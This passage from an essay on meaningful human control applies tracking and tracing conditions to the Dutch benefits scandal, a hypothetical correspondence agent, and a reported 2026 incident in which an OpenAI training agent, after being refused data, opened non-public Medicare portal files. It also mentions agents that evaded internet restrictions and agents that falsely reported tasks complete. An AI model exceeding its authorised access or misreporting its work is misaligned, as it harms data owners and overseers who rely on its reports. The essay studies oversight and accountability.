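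Schwarz bases her argument on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which also inspired tracking and tracing. She doubts that operators inside these systems can meet the account's conditions, and concludes that the human role shrinks but still legally counts as control.

Much of this is compatible with the theory it challenges. A system fails the tracing condition if the work has worn down the operator's judgement so far that she no longer sees herself as responsible. Designers must then change the system, rely on someone else or do without it. The theory also counts the device as part of the process by which people decide, so it does not treat technology as a neutral tool. An office could also act on Schwarz's three limits by mixing ordinary applications into the list, letting staff speak to applicants, and setting a minimum time for each decision.

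Her objection remains strong against the people who apply the test. Managers, inspectors and legislators also use these systems, and may come to judge them by speed and efficiency, which the systems measure best. Although no one is entirely free of this influence, the defenders' most promising answer is to include people whom the system has not trained, such as applicants, journalists and judges, who still notice when a demand for money is absurd. The 2023 experiment with Dutch officials suggests that society can also influence how people use these systems, since a public scandal may have changed how the officials treated advice.

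### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office paid working parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked it later. Over more than a decade, the office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far more money back than was fair, and many of them went into debt.

The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, a parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of her own contribution might have to repay the whole allowance. For instance, she could owe €9,000 because she could not account for €200. The office also investigated parents in groups, assuming that most members of a group were probably guilty. The committee blamed ministers, parliament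 and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

Software contributed to this, though officials could have applied the recovery rule and run the group investigations without it. The office used a self-learning program that scored applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the program's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff checking applications received no information about why an application had scored high.

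None of these reports uses the terms tracking and tracing. Applying the two conditions to their findings goes beyond the reports, and the result differs for the program and the recovery rule.

The program failed because two parents with otherwise identical applications could receive different scores if their nationalities differed, although nationality gave no good reason to suspect either of them. The staff could not detect this for the same reason that the loan officer with a single file could not. Article 14 would have helped somewhat by entitling the staff to a system whose output they could interpret and disregard.

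The recovery rule is a harder case because it did follow the state's reasons. Fraud by Bulgarian gangs had caused an outcry in 2013, politicians of many parties wanted the authorities to be strict, and the office was. The benefits system was therefore under society's control if that means following the reasons that moved the legislature and the ministers, but not if it means following good reasons, because an honest mistake over €200 and an invented child could lead to the same demand. A stop button would not have changed this, because an official could have ignored a risk score but still had to ask for all the money under the law as the office and the courts then read it.

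This is the strongest evidence in any of the three cases for defining tracking in terms of good reasons. It also shows the danger of letting society supply those reasons, because a democratic majority had demanded severity and the families who suffered from it were few and mostly unheard. The republican objection applies fully, since parents depended on the goodwill of an office they could not effectively challenge.

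Tracing failed in a way Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had imagined for weapons. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, concluded in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. She understood the problem but had no authority to correct it, and her superiors did not follow her advice. Ministers had the authority, but the committee found serious faults in how information reached them and parliament. On the public accountability gap, parliament had the power to demand explanations, but individual members pressed for years before they got adequate ones.

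How quickly the system responded to good reasons also matters. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families and called the office's treatment of them disproportionately harsh. In October 2019, the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which allowed the office to reduce a claim in proportion to the mistake. The court said the law's wording had always permitted this. In the 26 months between the report and the ruling, parents continued to receive demands for the full amount.

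## AI agents and the pace of AI development (2025 to 2026)

The Dutch benefits program had one task, scoring applications for risk, but an AI agent has no fixed task. It takes a goal in ordinary words, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account, sometimes for hours. Its makers cannot list the situations it will meet, because they don't know what people will ask it to do or what it will find along the way. Nobody reviews each step either, since having to approve every email would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. Both conditions for meaningful human control become harder to meet, because designers cannot prepare an agent to respond to every relevant reason, and someone may understand an agent well in general without knowing what it is doing at a given moment.

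### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues use an imagined agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group to illustrate the problem. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. At 40 items an hour over an eight-hour day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take her 2 hours and 40 minutes. She could look at weekly totals instead, but by then the agent would already have acted, and she could learn little from the totals about whether it acted as she would have wished.

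Suppose that 50 people ask for a meeting in one week, ten of them her students. The agent declines 12 requests, eight of them from students, because students tend to write at short notice when the diary is full. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but the agent has turned away 80 per cent of the students and 10 per cent of everyone else, and she considers supervision one of her main duties. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each has a good reason to see it, but as a result the confidential work circulates widely.

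On the proximity scale, the agent follows the proximal reasons perfectly but fails to follow a distal one. The Tesla at Williston had a similar fault, but most drivers want to arrive alive, so a carmaker can plan for that goal. The professor's obligations to her students, by contrast, depend on her position and priorities. A human assistant would learn these from conversation and the habits of the office. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an agent to do so, and that people must therefore state their distal reasons before it starts. An agent with access to the professor's old emails might infer a good deal about her priorities, but she could not tell what it had inferred until something went wrong.

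### What the overseer does beforehand

They call their proposal anticipatory oversight. The professor writes a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the work, and which comes first when they conflict;
- the limits of the agent's authority, including the tools, data and people that are out of bounds;
- the values and duties to weigh when no rule settles a case;
- the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or signs that its behaviour is drifting.

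The agent then works on its own. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda, and the cycle repeats. She might discover from the eight refused students a priority she never thought to write down.

The agenda satisfies the tracking condition only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes. Engineers can try to achieve this through training, restrictions inside the agent's software, and outside barriers such as a closed computing environment. They also have to let her express reasons with exceptions. For example, the agent may normally decline interviews, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. She needs a record short enough for one person to read, and her corrections must take effect before the next round of work.

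Baum and colleagues also reply to Veluwenkamp, who had objected that following a reason everyone shares cannot show who is responsible. They answer that the reasons in an agenda come from roles. Anyone may have grounds to keep unpublished work confidential, but this duty enters the professor's agenda because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy. They accept that this reply limits the theory to cases in which somebody has such a role. The reply works for the professor, but her role could identify her as responsible without tracking, since she supervises the students and put the agent to work. That is close to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, which was to use tracing, not tracking, to determine who is responsible.

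### Answering without being to blame

Their version of tracing depends on whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised it carefully enough. It does not depend on whether she foresaw the particular email that did the harm, because delegating to an agent means giving up that kind of foresight. The people whose interests the agenda should have protected, such as a neglected student, can demand her reasons even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed its options.

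She has to answer for what happened even if she did everything properly. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, after the strict offences in law that require no fault. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If she wrote a sound agenda and the software failed to follow it, the supplier must answer too, and neither can avoid answering by pointing to the other.

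The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can be answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's four authors, replies that taking precautions is already a response to those reasons, and that the professor had an opportunity to take them each time she revised the agenda. The reply is convincing as long as she owes only an explanation, because a careful person can say which precautions she took and admit that none covered this case. The demand for reasons would be much less fair if it turned into punishment, as it can for operators in a moral crumple zone.

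An organisation could also write an agenda, schedule inspections and learn nothing from either. Baum and colleagues admit this danger and claim only that their requirements make it easier to spot. They are not optimistic about current agents, citing tests by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. They conclude that if effective oversight of high-risk agents requires an agenda, and agents cannot yet follow one reliably, people should postpone using them. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, but does not yet cover institutions as supervisors. This is a large omission, since companies and public bodies will presumably run many of the most powerful agents.

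Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, stay closer to the idea of a person who can step in. They define meaningful human control as the unity of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, and they divide authority by risk. Software may decide alone on routine work such as data entry. People supervise its proposals on moderately risky work such as content moderation, and they make the decision themselves where lives are at stake. Organisations could apply this scheme now, unlike the normative agenda. But it assumes that someone can grade a task before the work begins, and the risk of an agent's task depends partly on the steps the agent chooses. Looking up figures on public spending, for example, would surely be graded as routine, even though an agent could take risky steps to find them.

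### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. After one agent was refused certain data, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The files contained aggregate figures, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

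Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August during a review of what its models had done in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff first dealt with the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

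On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation". More cases had emerged by then. Officials had first mentioned three other government websites, where they believed the agent had used only public information. By 10 October OpenAI had reported a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026). An agent had also entered a research database at New South Wales's crime statistics office. OpenAI told the state about this access within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring.

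None of these reports mentions tracking or tracing, so applying the two conditions to this case goes beyond them. The agent responded very well to one reason, the request for figures. The refusal should have been a reason to stop, or at least to ask somebody, but it only changed what the agent tried next. If Kwon is right that the models acted in ways they "were not directed to", whoever set the task did not want this either. The agent therefore failed the tracking condition, whether one counts the reasons people actually had or the reasons they ought to have had. The small harm does not change this conclusion, since nothing suggests that the agent avoided more sensitive files because they were sensitive.

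In OpenAI's defence, this happened during training, which developers use partly to find and correct such behaviour. But the developers gave the model access to the live internet, much as Uber tested its unfinished software on the streets of Tempe. If they had kept the model away from the live internet, the system as a whole would have complied with the government's refusal even though the model did not. Separate lanes for automated cars are a similar safeguard.

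The tracing condition is hardly better satisfied. According to Information Age, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Somebody at OpenAI presumably decided to give it internet access in that state, and could have foreseen that it might access something it should not, even if not this particular portal. But the company took almost eight weeks to notice what had happened, and engineers cannot prevent harm from actions they learn about two months later. Kwon's willingness to answer in October does not satisfy the condition, which has to hold while the system is running.

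### What OpenAI and the government owed the public

Public accountability worked better, though it came late. The committee met most of Bovens's criteria for a forum, since it questioned the company in public and could pass judgement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. On 12 October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

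The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report by the aggregator HeadTopics. Disclosure had also depended on OpenAI's own judgement. Kwon said that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions" and would support a legal duty to report.

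The government also owed an explanation, because its own systems had missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's promise to find out why. On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but the government did not release the review's findings, although it had reason to, since it was demanding prompt disclosure from a company. He called the new reporting duty mandatory, but the recommendation was to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The public learned about the unread email and the nine days largely because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents.

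### Who sets the pace

In 2026 people debated the political ideal of social control over technology mainly as a question of speed. A July letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The debate centred on safety and competition, and reading it in terms of tracking and tracing extends the theory. Under the tracking condition, the questions would be whether development slows when there is good reason to slow it, and whose reasons can slow it.

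Some companies slowed down. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September after another agent had evaded restrictions on internet access. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence against strict determinism, since nothing outside the companies forced them to continue.

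The companies also decided for themselves what counted as a good reason to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The public was in the same position as the couriers with a considerate director. Competition also limits a company's freedom to stop. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, so its pace now depended partly on theirs.

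Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. It could hardly have carried out the other two alone, because they need rivals and governments to take part.

### The cases for and against slowing down

Agents are a strong argument for slower AI development. A company that needs eight weeks to discover what a model did in training may start building the next one before it has learned from the first. Amodei adds that AI systems are beginning to help improve their successors, which could leave fewer people with the understanding that tracing requires. Collingridge's dilemma also supports a slower pace, which gives a society more time to learn about a technology before depending on it.

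Opponents doubt that a general slowdown is necessary or wise. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that it was not needed and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". People who make such statements often worry that another country would take the lead. A slowdown would also delay any benefits from the technology, and an agreement among today's leading companies could protect them from new competitors.

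Zuckerberg's argument is sound for faults that a company can see and has an interest in correcting. It is weaker for risks that fall on outsiders, as the Medicare breach did. Competition is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a joint slowdown if each side can check the other's compliance. That condition is hard to meet, and without it a slowdown would mostly restrain those who keep their promises. If a company pauses for two weeks but nobody outside it learns anything or gains a say, the public has no more control over development than before.

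On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. This could help with tracing, because an auditor who reads the training records might notice in days what took OpenAI weeks to find. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. As reported, its terms cover how companies supervise themselves but not how fast they develop AI. They also leave open whether a parliament or a court could question the auditor, and without such a forum the accord does little for public accountability.

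More than 20 countries, including Australia, have called for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, but the United States and China have not joined them, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Australia is planning a safety regulator and independent checks of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Its parliamentary committee also wants companies to be allowed to train models in the country only if they let security agencies see them early. This would give Australia some influence over the pace of work on its own territory, but much less over a model being trained overseas, even one that can reach Australian websites.
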